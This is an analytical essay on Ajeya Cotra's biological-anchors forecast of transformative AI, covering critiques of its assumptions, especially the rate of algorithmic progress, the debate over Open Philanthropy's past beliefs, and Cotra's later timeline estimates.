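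Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that past forecasts fit Platt's rule only loosely. He added that the report did not force anyone to a date 30 years away. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis but had medians of 15 years or less. He also defended the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yudkowsky had used as a cautionary example. In 1988 Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky argued that this forecast will look impressive for its time if transformative AI comes within a few decades, since most people then assumed nothing of the kind was close.

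Karnofsky's main defence was that Yudkowsky had misread the model's purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out to him. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on long tasks. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money and data, spread through the economy and gradually become less narrow. But on Cotra's trends, developers could afford almost absurdly large training runs by 2060. If brute force could work at that scale, they would probably have built transformative AI by then, either that way or by a cheaper method. The model could therefore show which forecasts were hard to defend, even if it couldn't identify a year.

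| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra's 2022 estimate of 35% by 2036 is within Karnofsky's range, but his own estimate later moved outside it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion that began in December 2025, he put the chance above 50% by about 2031. The model had not set a reliable limit on how early a reasonable forecast could be.

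The limit on how late transformative AI could arrive assumes that a big enough network of roughly the existing kind would work at all. Yudkowsky rejected this premise. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design was a strong contender, and saw no reason to expect an entirely different approach to dominate by 2040. So far the evidence favors Karnofsky, because the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks. But they don't cleanly test Yudkowsky's prediction, since developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning to text prediction.

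In her revision, Cotra used the GPT-N anchor to put significant weight on scaling a language model to about the size of a brain, which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky expected to fail. She moved towards his dates but became more confident in a route he had dismissed.

Alexander's answer to the spaceship problem was more modest than Karnofsky's. He argued that the brain is at least some evidence if natural and artificial designs usually differ in efficiency by only a few orders of magnitude and if computation drives AI progress fairly reliably. A researcher who defended Cotra's approach in the 2025 discussion admitted that support for the first condition was thin, coming mostly from an eight-page document comparing natural and human designs. The researcher wanted more examples, clearer rules for choosing what to compare, and a check on whether the efficiency gap had stayed the same since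 1950 or 2000.

### How much depends on Moore's law?

Nostalgebraist argued in *On bio anchors* that Cotra's result depends on Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. This critique may have come too late to affect her revision, since a reader suggested it for Aldred's list only in September 2022, but it is still a good test of the framework. The table shows how the medium-horizon anchor's middle estimate changes if one of Cotra's 2020 trends stops in 2025 and the others continue. It uses her assumption that algorithmic progress halves this anchor's requirement every two years, so its first date is a little earlier than the 2046 or 2047 that halving every three years gives.

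| Trend that stops in 2025 | Year the training run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | about 2044 |
| Better algorithms | about 2061 |
| Higher spending | about 2065 |
| Cheaper computation | after 2200 |

These are rough calculations, but the last row differs greatly from the others because Cotra limited the other two trends. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce this anchor's requirement only about a thousandfold, and she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. Once both limits apply, only economic growth can close the remaining gap. Without the limit on algorithms, the last date would be about 2054.

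Nostalgebraist was therefore right about the model. *Ajeya Cotra*, a page on a wiki about Alexander's blog, quotes a related objection, that the report shows no awareness of what argument it is making. The hardware trend is a fair example, because most discussion of the report concerned brains, worms and genomes, and none of that biology gives any reason to expect chips to keep getting cheaper for decades. Cotra left the rate of that trend unchanged in 2022.

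### Should she have averaged the anchors?

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, five months before Cotra posted the report. Cotra combined the anchors by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions, although the anchors contradict one another. Roodman objected, pointing out that all of them are supposed to estimate the same quantity. The Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result.

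Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at 10³¹ FLOP and another at 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging them equally gives a distribution with two humps, one around each figure. Multiplying them gives a single, narrower hump around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Under either anchor alone, that amount is only about a fifth as likely as the anchor's central value. Roodman knew this looked odd. He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, rather than apply the rule mechanically.

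He preferred a single model with two levels of training. At the lower level, one network learns, as an animal does while growing up. At the upper level, researchers search through possible designs, as evolution did.

Readers who later discussed his review thought he had misunderstood the anchors. Multiplication suits two measurements of the same thing, such as readings from two thermometers in one room. Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will require, so if short tasks are enough, the long-horizon anchor is wrong. Averaging is the normal way to handle rival hypotheses. This reply works well for the three neural-network anchors but less well for the evolution anchor, which one of the same readers described as a soft upper bound. It isn't a rival to a lower estimate, because both can be true.

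The choice of method affects the forecast's spread more than its midpoint. In the example above, both methods give the same midpoint. Cotra had Roodman's comments before she published but still averaged the anchors. In 2022 she added a seventh anchor instead of merging the six she had.

### Kokotajlo's case for an earlier date

Daniel Kokotajlo admired the framework but criticised its inputs. He called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and thought everyone should derive a forecast from some version of it. He compared it to a climate model, rather than a line extended through past temperatures. Karnofsky used the same comparison to make nearly the opposite point, writing that climate modellers try to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra had left out factors that were almost certain to matter.

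Kokotajlo thought she had set the computation requirements too high. He came closest to rebutting her publicly in an essay called *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. The title refers to an increase of twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, which would bring the computation used for GPT-3 to about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's weights made it only somewhat more likely than not that this much would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Kokotajlo put substantially more probability on lower amounts than Cotra did. He also worried that the requirement would fall faster than she projected.

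When he went through her spreadsheet and changed each input to what he believed, he got a median of around 2030. Alexander did the same in *Biological Anchors* and got about 2065. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, dropped the long-horizon one, and cut the spending cap to 0.1% of output. He also assumed slower economic growth and hardware progress, but faster algorithmic progress.

Yudkowsky thought results like these discredited the method. He wrote that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and then look for inputs that match. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he agreed that intuition still plays a central part. His defence is reasonable but limited. Two people can use the spreadsheet to find that they disagree about, say, training requirements and not about chip prices, but they can't use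 it to settle who is right.

### What she accepted and what she still rejected

In her post, Cotra names people beside the first, second and fourth reasons on her list. She names Carl Shulman each time, along with Paul Christiano on the lower bar for transformative AI, Kokotajlo on training with short tasks, and Tom Davidson on how investment and AI itself could speed up research.

In a later account included on the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra*, Alexander said that reading Davidson's work convinced Cotra and explained part of the revision. This is consistent with the recollection of an engineer on Davidson's project, who said the basic model had existed as a spreadsheet since at least December 2021, eight months before Cotra's post.

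Any influence beyond these credits can only be inferred. Her GPT-N anchor moves probability towards lower amounts of computation, as Kokotajlo had urged, but she thanks him only for discussing short tasks. Yudkowsky may have influenced her as one of the people who kept telling her that her dates were too late. But none of her seven reasons uses his argument, and if she had accepted it, she would have stopped using the brain to set the size of the model.

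She also listed some claims that were popular among people with short timelines but that she still didn't believe. She did not expect a sudden jump in ability when somebody stumbled on a "deep core of intelligence". She thought the first transformative systems would probably resemble existing ones combined with techniques already in wide use, such as search and retrieval of stored text.

She also did not expect transformative AI to be cheap or to come from a small company. She gave roughly a 15% chance that its developer would be worth less than 2% as much as the biggest technology company. She thought a lab that was small in 2022 might well build it, but would probably have grown enormous first. Moving her whole forecast earlier had raised her probability of cheap development a little, because budgets would have less time to grow.

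Her last disagreement was with Kokotajlo, who wanted to forecast the "point of no return", after which people could do little to change how AI turns out, instead of the arrival of transformative AI. Cotra doubted that such a point existed. She thought changing course would get steadily harder, but that drastic options such as shutting down every data centre would remain possible until very late. When a reader suggested that the first hugely popular AI product would mark the point, she answered that people could still do plenty afterwards, including AI safety research.

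### Did social pressure choose the numbers?

Cotra said she was reluctant to move far from a number she had published, which biased her toward later dates, but her social circle mostly expected transformative AI soon, which biased her toward earlier ones. She admitted she was less curious than she should be about people who thought her dates were too early. She also found it harder to imagine worlds in which AI progresses slowly, because more would change before transformative AI arrived, and she found those worlds less engaging. She wasn't sure whether her revised dates matched her friends' or were still later.

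In 2026 a reader of Alexander's retrospective suggested that social pressure might have more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance. Alexander had blamed the model's late date mainly on its assumption of slow algorithmic progress. The reader suspected that if Cotra had got that input right, she would have adjusted another until the answer sounded respectable again, through ordinary motivated reasoning rather than deceit. When opinion around her later moved towards earlier dates, her estimate did too, although she said most of her reasons came from thinking and conversation rather than events.

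Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose a different figure for algorithmic progress because so little research existed, and that most of her other inputs had turned out roughly right. The reader answered that she had plenty of freedom, since her own 2022 post lists several ways to get an earlier date from the model.

Cotra's original median of 2050 looks suspiciously conventional. Alexander noticed in 2022 that four of her six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although their estimates of the computation needed differed enormously. Metaculus had a median of 2052, and AI experts surveyed before her report gave 2062. A commenter on her revision similarly observed that people with quite different arguments about timelines tended to end up with similar medians.

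The anchors agree, though, partly because exponential growth in affordable computation turns large differences in the computation required into modest differences in time. The medians of the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors differ 3,000-fold, but under the trends she projects, only about ten years separate them. This doesn't explain why Metaculus forecasters agreed, but some of them may have read her report.

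There is also written evidence of a tilt towards later dates. Karnofsky wrote that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tended to adjust their forecasts in a conservative direction because they thought a claim of this kind carried a burden of proof. He would normally assign a probability of 60% to 65% to something if he would be "mildly surprised" by it not happening, but he lowered this to 50% for transformative AI by 2060.

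The evidence is mixed on whether other people's opinions influenced the revision. The reader conceded that the great shift in opinion came with ChatGPT, after Cotra had already moved. But her post says that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong since 2020, so opinion in her own circle had changed before she revised her median. On the other hand, the hardware correction fixed a checkable error of nearly tenfold, and she gave her reasons less weight than her own model would have, so she could have justified a larger change if she had been eager to catch up with friends.

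Her surroundings probably influenced which arguments she examined more than how she judged them. She worked through the case for earlier dates with people who mostly believed it, and rarely heard a detailed case for later ones. So she could have judged every argument fairly and still found more mistakes on one side. Nobody can measure how many of the ten years this explains. The theory that outsiders pushed her first date later and insiders pushed her second one earlier could explain almost any pair of dates.

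### What did Open Philanthropy believe?

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, shifted his criticism from Cotra to her employer, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, so its beliefs could shape the field. He thought it had held a median of 30 years or more and put the chance of AI ruin at 10% or less, and that it had based its grants and public message on these beliefs, which he considered badly founded. His examples were Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the two reports represented its view and that MIRI should expect it to make funding decisions on roughly that basis.

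He asked insiders to prove him wrong, but set a demanding standard. He wanted to see that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had directed substantial money before ChatGPT was released. Evidence that staff had freely discussed other views would not count.

One researcher who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded agreed that the two numbers were a fair summary of the organisation in 2020, but did not remember any effort to promote them. A member of staff had once refused to say what they believed, for fear that grantees would adopt the same belief to please them. lukeprog denied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had a single institutional view.

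The stronger reply was about how a forecast affects grants. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that this was an important reason for giving AI risk such high priority. Other participants said that staff deliberately favoured work that would help if AI came early, because they thought they would have more influence in that case.

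A funder with a late median need not make grants that assume late arrival. Suppose transformative AI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, as Cotra thought in 2020, and a grant does six times as much good if AI arrives by then. Early arrival then contributes 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 units of expected value and the remaining cases contribute 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so more than half of the grant's expected value comes from the less likely case.

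Karnofsky conceded that "bad AI timelines" might be a fair description of his old forecast, but denied that bad forecasts had led to bad decisions. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, since many of them wanted more money for technical research and less work on policy.

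Yudkowsky was unmoved, and compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week while others are trying to fill the lifeboats. He also argued that researchers learn what their funders want to hear, so money given "just in case" tends to buy papers that do more harm than good. He did not estimate how much of this came from funders choosing agreeable people and how much from researchers censoring themselves.

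Some recollections support his suspicion that public statements and private beliefs differed. One participant described a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would hear that AI was important and miss the danger. Less evidence supports the idea that the organisation suppressed forecasts of early AI until ChatGPT made them respectable. It published Davidson's report two months after ChatGPT, but the engineer who worked on the report said the final version was essentially ready before then.

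Participants also disagreed about whether Cotra's forecast now looked less accurate than Yudkowsky's. He had never published a formal median, but one commenter inferred a date between 2028 and 2030 from a half-serious bet and a tweet. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would prove closer than Cotra if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy alone arrived before 2037, and gave that about a 55% chance. Yudkowsky objected that he had really said nobody knew, and that Cotra's dates were too late if he had to name a direction. Another participant pointed out that Cotra had forecast an economic transformation, and said their own median for that was still 2045.

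Cotra's 2022 post is useful evidence because she wrote it before the dispute. By her account, Open Philanthropy was short of good grants to make, not money, so her median did not limit its total spending on AI risk. It could still have affected who received the money. She also expected the new date to make her "less sheepish" about urgency, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view about the public message.

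## Which assumption did the revision leave too low?

Cotra's revision barely changed her 2020 model's assumption about how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation that training requires. She had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates are closer to 200%, which means a given amount of computation achieves three times as much after one year. In his February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blames this error more than any other for the model's late median.

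Alexander took his figures from John Crox, who in 2025 compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data on what developers had done. Alexander thinks most of Crox's corrections to Davidson also apply to Cotra. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

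They also left out the length of training runs. According to Epoch AI, the time developers spend training a leading language model has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This omission probably matters less for Cotra than it seems to. She forecast how many dollars a developer would spend on a run and how much computation each dollar would buy, so a longer run appears in her model as a more expensive one. The growth should also end soon, since runs of more than about nine months rarely make economic sense and developers are on course to reach that length around 2027.

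### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 network needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. Across the six, the computation needed halved roughly every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

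She also had Hernandez and Brown's report that, on unchanged hardware, the running time of commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. According to Paul Christiano, an older survey of six fields, Grace (2013), suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra did not examine the survey closely because most of it predated the deep-learning boom.

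She then assumed slower progress than these sources implied, because she doubted that researchers could optimise directly for a model nobody had built. She also thought that halving the computation needed to train it might require advances in several partly separate areas, such as vision, language and movement. She warned that this left "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust the figures the other way.

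The table shows the rates she chose. The last column is the most she thought better algorithms could ever reduce each requirement from its 2020 level.

| Anchor | Time to halve the requirement | Gain per year | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.2 times | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1.3 times | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.3 times | 1,000-fold |
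| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.4 times | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 1.4 times | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.4 times | 100,000-fold |

Most of the error came from Hernandez and Brown's study, which estimated a gain of 1.7 times a year, while newer estimates put it at 3. Cotra then lowered the study's figure to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, which suits rates that compound, the study accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 3 and 1.3, and Cotra's adjustment accounts for the rest.

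Later research helps explain why image classifiers were a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten points out that the measured pace of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 classifier had become an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute. The most capable systems have much more room for improvement.

Cotra had also considered the choice of task, but expected it to bias the estimate in the other direction. Her reasoning made sense in 2020, when most benchmarks were narrow. It applies less now that developers work directly on making general-purpose language models cheaper and better, since these models are close to the kind of system she expected to become transformative.

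### A question from August 2022

A reader commenting on Cotra's 2022 post asked whether she still assumed that algorithms doubled in efficiency every two and a half years. The reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch and others that newer data suggested a doubling about every year. Another reader replied that Hernandez and Brown seemed to be the only published source. This second reader added that the study had also found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems, but had some sympathy for Cotra's caution.

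None of her seven reasons directly corrects her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. The fourth affects it indirectly, since more investment and help from AI would speed up research on algorithms. But that is a reason to expect future progress to be faster than the past trend, and her estimate of the past trend was itself too low.

An error in a growth rate can matter more than Cotra's hardware correction because it compounds. The correction was a one-time increase, by a factor of 9.4, in the computation a dollar could buy. The difference between growing 1.4-fold a year and growing 3-fold a year reaches a factor of 9.4 after three years and about 1,800 after ten.

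She had little published evidence to go on, though. Epoch AI's study of algorithmic progress in language models did not appear until 2024.

### What a faster rate does to the date

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with roughly 10²³ FLOP. Twelve orders of magnitude more would be 10³⁵ FLOP, a little above the median of the medium-horizon anchor. The number of years needed to reach that level is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

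| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Year reached, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Davidson's original model, according to Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times (Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3 times (the 3.6, with only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times (actual growth, according to Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |

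Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress closes most of the gap between the second and last rows. This supports Alexander's claim that one correction would have brought the forecast very close to what people now expect.

The illustration simplifies Cotra's model by assuming a single requirement and growth that never slows. She used a wide range of requirements and limited both spending and algorithmic progress. The limit on algorithmic progress is as important as its rate. The next table gives the year in which the medium-horizon anchor's middle estimate becomes affordable if hardware and spending follow her 2020 trends.

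| Gain from better algorithms per year | With her 1,000-fold limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (Cotra) | 2044 | 2043 |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown) | 2044 | 2039 |
| 2 times (the reader's figure in August 2022) | 2044 | 2036 or 2037 |
| 3 times (newer estimates) | 2044 | 2032 or 2033 |

The dates are rough, because they treat the limit as a hard stop. With the limit in place, a faster rate makes no difference. Even at Cotra's own rate, better algorithms cut the required computation by the full factor of a thousand by 2040, about four years before anyone can afford the training run. At a faster rate, developers would reach the limit sooner but would still have to wait for cheaper chips and bigger budgets. The forecast from her full model would still move somewhat, because the model includes cases in which training takes much less computation and becomes affordable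 before the limit applies.

Alexander's claim therefore holds only if Cotra had also changed her view of how far algorithms could go. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years, so progress since 2020 would already have reached her limit. If the newer estimates apply to transformative models, that limit was too low as well.

Combining the faster rate with her 2022 corrections gives much earlier dates. With the limit removed and the hardware corrected, the middle estimate becomes affordable in about 2031. If the model can also be ten times smaller because it only has to automate AI research, the date is around 2029.

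### Two corrections behind the date of 2030

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to get the date of about 2030 that Astral Codex Ten attributes to putting in Epoch's numbers, and faster growth was only one of them. The dates below are for AI that can do essentially all the work people did in 2020. The starting point is the central scenario of Davidson's interactive model, which gives a slightly earlier date than the median in his report.

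| Change to the model | Date |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates for computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
| A lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then assumed that growth would slow from 2025, because companies could not keep increasing their spending so fast. Crox's central scenario gave 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035. The average of the three is about 2030.

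Crox based the lower requirement on a guess that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated their effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, that puts full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less than the 10³⁶ in Davidson's original scenario.

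Crox called this change the more debatable of the two. He based the 2.5% on tests of AI on research-engineering tasks and interviews with researchers, but admitted it was hard to measure. A true figure of 0.25% or 15% would have changed the result substantially.

Crox's work is therefore weaker support for Alexander's diagnosis than the review suggests. Epoch's growth rates moved the date by about six years, and some of that came from faster growth in physical computation. The lower computation requirement, applied alone, moved it by eight years. Cotra studied that requirement more than any other input, and her anchors were meant to estimate it. Crox's figure is well within her range, between the medians of her short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, but it suggests that she may have put too much weight on the higher anchors.

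### A fixed number for an uncertain rate

Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had questioned the rate in 2022. He argued that algorithms for language models were improving faster than those for vision. He also thought the usual estimates left out progress in the compilers and programming tools that let developers get more out of their chips.

His best guess was that efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which means it grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. This was faster than Cotra's rate, but well short of a factor of 3 and no faster than Hernandez and Brown's original figure. He reached a median of 2036 partly by changing other inputs, such as assuming a much smaller model than Cotra had.

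Hobbhahn also criticized Cotra's model for using single values for trends such as algorithmic progress and the price of computation, even though it used probability distributions for the computation required. He thought this made the model overconfident, and that it should use distributions that change over time for these trends.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had removed the limit on algorithmic progress and considered the four rates in the table above equally likely. The compute in the medium-horizon anchor's middle estimate would have had a one-in-four chance of becoming affordable by about 2033. With the rate fixed at Cotra's value, it had no chance before the 2040s. The model did allow for early dates through its lower anchors, but it gave only about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

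Alexander thinks a formal analysis with distributions for every trend might have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input. The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to noticing this when he argued that the model depended on Moore's law and added, almost in passing, that Cotra's algorithm forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander concludes that Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result could depend on one or two rough guesses.

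### How fast do algorithms improve?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of algorithmic progress in large language models (LLMs). Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year. They adjusted for falling hardware prices and looked only at open models to reduce the effects of competition between companies.

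These figures agree closely, but they don't all measure the same quantity. Epoch measured training computation, Amodei gave an informed guess, and Gundlach and colleagues started from prices. Epoch's result is also less precise than the eight-month figure suggests. Epoch describes progress from 2014 to 2024 as equivalent to doubling the available computation every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

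Even the bottom of that range is above Cotra's rate for every anchor, so her rates were too low on any of these estimates, though by how much is uncertain. With growth of 1.8 times a year and no limit, the training compute in the medium-horizon estimate would become affordable around 2038, five or six years later than with growth of 3 times a year.

Algorithmic progress may not be separable from growth in computation, though Cotra and Davidson both model them as separate factors that multiply. Epoch AI gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used about 31 million hours, on more powerful chips, for the largest version of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek used less computation largely because it had better algorithms, but the most important of them work best at large scale.

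If many algorithms help only in large training runs, some of the progress since 2020 happened because developers had more computation. This would help explain why a study of small image classifiers found slower progress. It also means algorithmic progress and growth in computation could slow together. Once companies can no longer increase their spending quickly, algorithmic progress may fall below a factor of 3 a year, and the more demanding anchors would then take longer to reach than a constant rate implies.

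### Does a median around 2050 still stand?

Alexander writes that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Since nobody yet knows when such AI will arrive, he compares the forecast with current opinion, which he says mostly ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He treats it as a forecast of artificial general intelligence, while Cotra was forecasting transformative AI.

The difference could be many years. The world economy now grows 2% to 3% a year, so the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition means growth of 20% to 30%. Cotra acknowledged in her report that most economists consider even 6% implausible this century. A participant in the dispute over Open Philanthropy's past beliefs thought that, under this strict definition, a median of about 2050 was still reasonable and events had not refuted Cotra's dates.

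This is a good defence of the date. An AI that outperforms every human researcher would not by itself make the economy grow by 20% a year, and a forecast with a median of 2050 can't be proved wrong in 2026. But the assumption about algorithms was too low whatever event the model was supposed to predict. Cotra's 2050 was also the year she thought somebody could afford to train a transformative model, and more efficient algorithms bring that year forward.

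Anyone who accepts the faster rate and keeps a median of 2045 or 2050 must disagree with another part of the model. Training might take far more computation than Cotra's middle anchors suggest. Or software that can do any remote job might not be enough for explosive growth, because building factories, power stations and robots takes time. Slow adoption by cautious companies is a weaker reason, since she defines transformative AI by what would happen if people used the software everywhere it was profitable.

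Hobbhahn's later views show how much forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI can differ. In December 2023 he moved his median for AGI to 2030 or earlier, but he said he was mostly confused about transformative AI because he had conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy.

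## What dates has she given since 2022?

Since 2022, Cotra has given long-range dates for seven different milestones. The dates have moved earlier, but part of that shift may come from the change in milestones.

| When | Milestone | Her date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% by late 2036 |
| January 2025 | AI helps a company's AI researchers as much as if they worked ten times as fast | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031 or 2032 |
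| October 2025 | Top-human-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best expert at any remote task | Probably the early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and expand itself without people | Plausibly within 5 to 10 years |
| Early 2026 | AI research parity: losing the AI would slow AI research more than losing the people | 50% by early 2030 |
| Early 2026 | AI production parity: the same for chips, power and everything else AI runs on | 50% by mid-2032 |
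| 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | 50% within 10 years |

### October 2022: still about 2040

Two months after her revision, Cotra repeated her median of about 2040 in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). She used the same definition of transformative AI and added that AI kept for military use would still count, even if the economic growth it made possible never happened.

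In principle, her kind of model gives an upper bound on the date, as Karnofsky had argued. She treated the result as a median because such forecasts oversimplify and earlier ones had given dates for AI that were too early.

Cotra recommended checking the result against simpler methods. One is Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only the fact that something hasn't happened yet. After about 70 years of AI research without transformative AI, the rule gives

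chance within the next n years = n / (n + 71)

The simple estimate puts the chance of transformative AI in the 18 years to 2040 at about 20%, so her 50% depends on more specific beliefs about AI. She mentioned that the field had never been so large or so well funded, which is a reason to raise the simple estimate.

When the interviewer asked whether a lack of training data could limit AI, she called this one of the few things that might make her forecast badly wrong. She doubted it would stop progress, because once a training run costs a billion dollars, it makes sense to pay scientists and engineers to write data for it, and a model trained by reinforcement learning produces much of its own data. She also thought that if transformative AI did not arrive within 20 to 30 years, it would be much more likely to need a new paradigm.

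### Three medians in 2023

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, invited Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch) to a three-hour written debate, published as *AI Timelines*. They estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023, whether or not employers actually used it. Cotra's median was 13 years away (2036), Kokotajlo's was 4 (2027) and Erdil's was 40 (2063).

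By this time Cotra had changed her mind about the rate of algorithmic progress, which her 2022 revision had left too low. She and Kokotajlo both endorsed a comment in which Erdil guessed that better algorithms were roughly doubling effective compute every year. That rate is well above the 1.2 to 1.4 times a year in her 2020 report, but below later estimates of about 3 times a year.

Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed on most points. Both expected transformative AI to consist of agents built from language models, with a lot of further engineering. Cotra said training on short tasks now looked like the default to her, and she named Kokotajlo among the few people whose published views in 2020 had been clearly more accurate than hers. But his estimate of the training computation needed was a few orders of magnitude lower than hers.

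Kokotajlo thought a model might need little training on long tasks. In his example, it would learn from 100 trillion short examples and at most 100 million tasks that each lasted a million seconds, or about 12 days. If each short example lasts one second, the short examples contain 10¹⁴ seconds of experience and the long tasks add no more than that, so they would at most double the computation.

Cotra had two technical reasons to expect that developers would need larger models and more engineering than Kokotajlo thought:

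- **In-context learning.** GPT-4 could learn the rules of an unfamiliar party game from its prompt alone, but Cotra thought language models were still far worse than people at learning new things this way and weren't improving very quickly.
- **Robustness.** Models still behaved erratically when they met strange or hostile inputs. Five or ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for self-driving cars except in rare situations, and handling those had taken bigger models and years of work on the cars.

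She did not think either problem would prevent transformative AI. She argued that almost any uncertainty makes a four-year forecast too early, because so little could make AI arrive even sooner. Erdil asked why the same argument didn't apply to a 20-year forecast. Cotra answered that there are many more examples of big, difficult society-wide changes happening in 20 years than in four.

She was also cautious because useful products had arrived slowly. The products of 2023 were about as good as she had imagined those of 2021 would be. Kokotajlo admitted he had been wrong about this too. He had assumed that if a fast route to advanced AI existed, at least one company would pursue it enthusiastically. He thought such delays would add a few years but would not increase the computation required.

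### Would AI engineers make research ten times faster?

Kokotajlo thought his team at OpenAI could work about ten times as fast if it had AI engineers that thought ten times as fast as people. Cotra expected a smaller speed-up from the first systems that seemed to do an engineer's job, because companies would have to fit them into their work and then reorganise the work around them. She expected the speed-up to grow as companies did this.

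Habryka raised the objection that more engineers might not help much if progress came mainly from larger training runs. Kokotajlo replied that about half of past progress had come from better algorithms, and Cotra said that each new generation of models had depended on a lot of engineering.

Three years later, Tom Davidson returned to the question in *Updates from METR report* (2026), after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He argues that extra research labour produced this speed-up without hitting a shortage of computation, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the objection. He still thinks computation could plausibly become the limit later, and notes that some algorithms may only emerge in larger training runs. His argument depends on AI having caused most of the speed-up, which Tadepalli disputes in an analysis of Anthropic's computation.

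The same evidence supports Cotra's higher bar. She estimates that AI now helps Anthropic's researchers as much as if they worked ten times as fast, but that the company's models improve only about twice as quickly. Kokotajlo had expected AI engineers to speed up research about tenfold, though he was not talking about the growth of computation.

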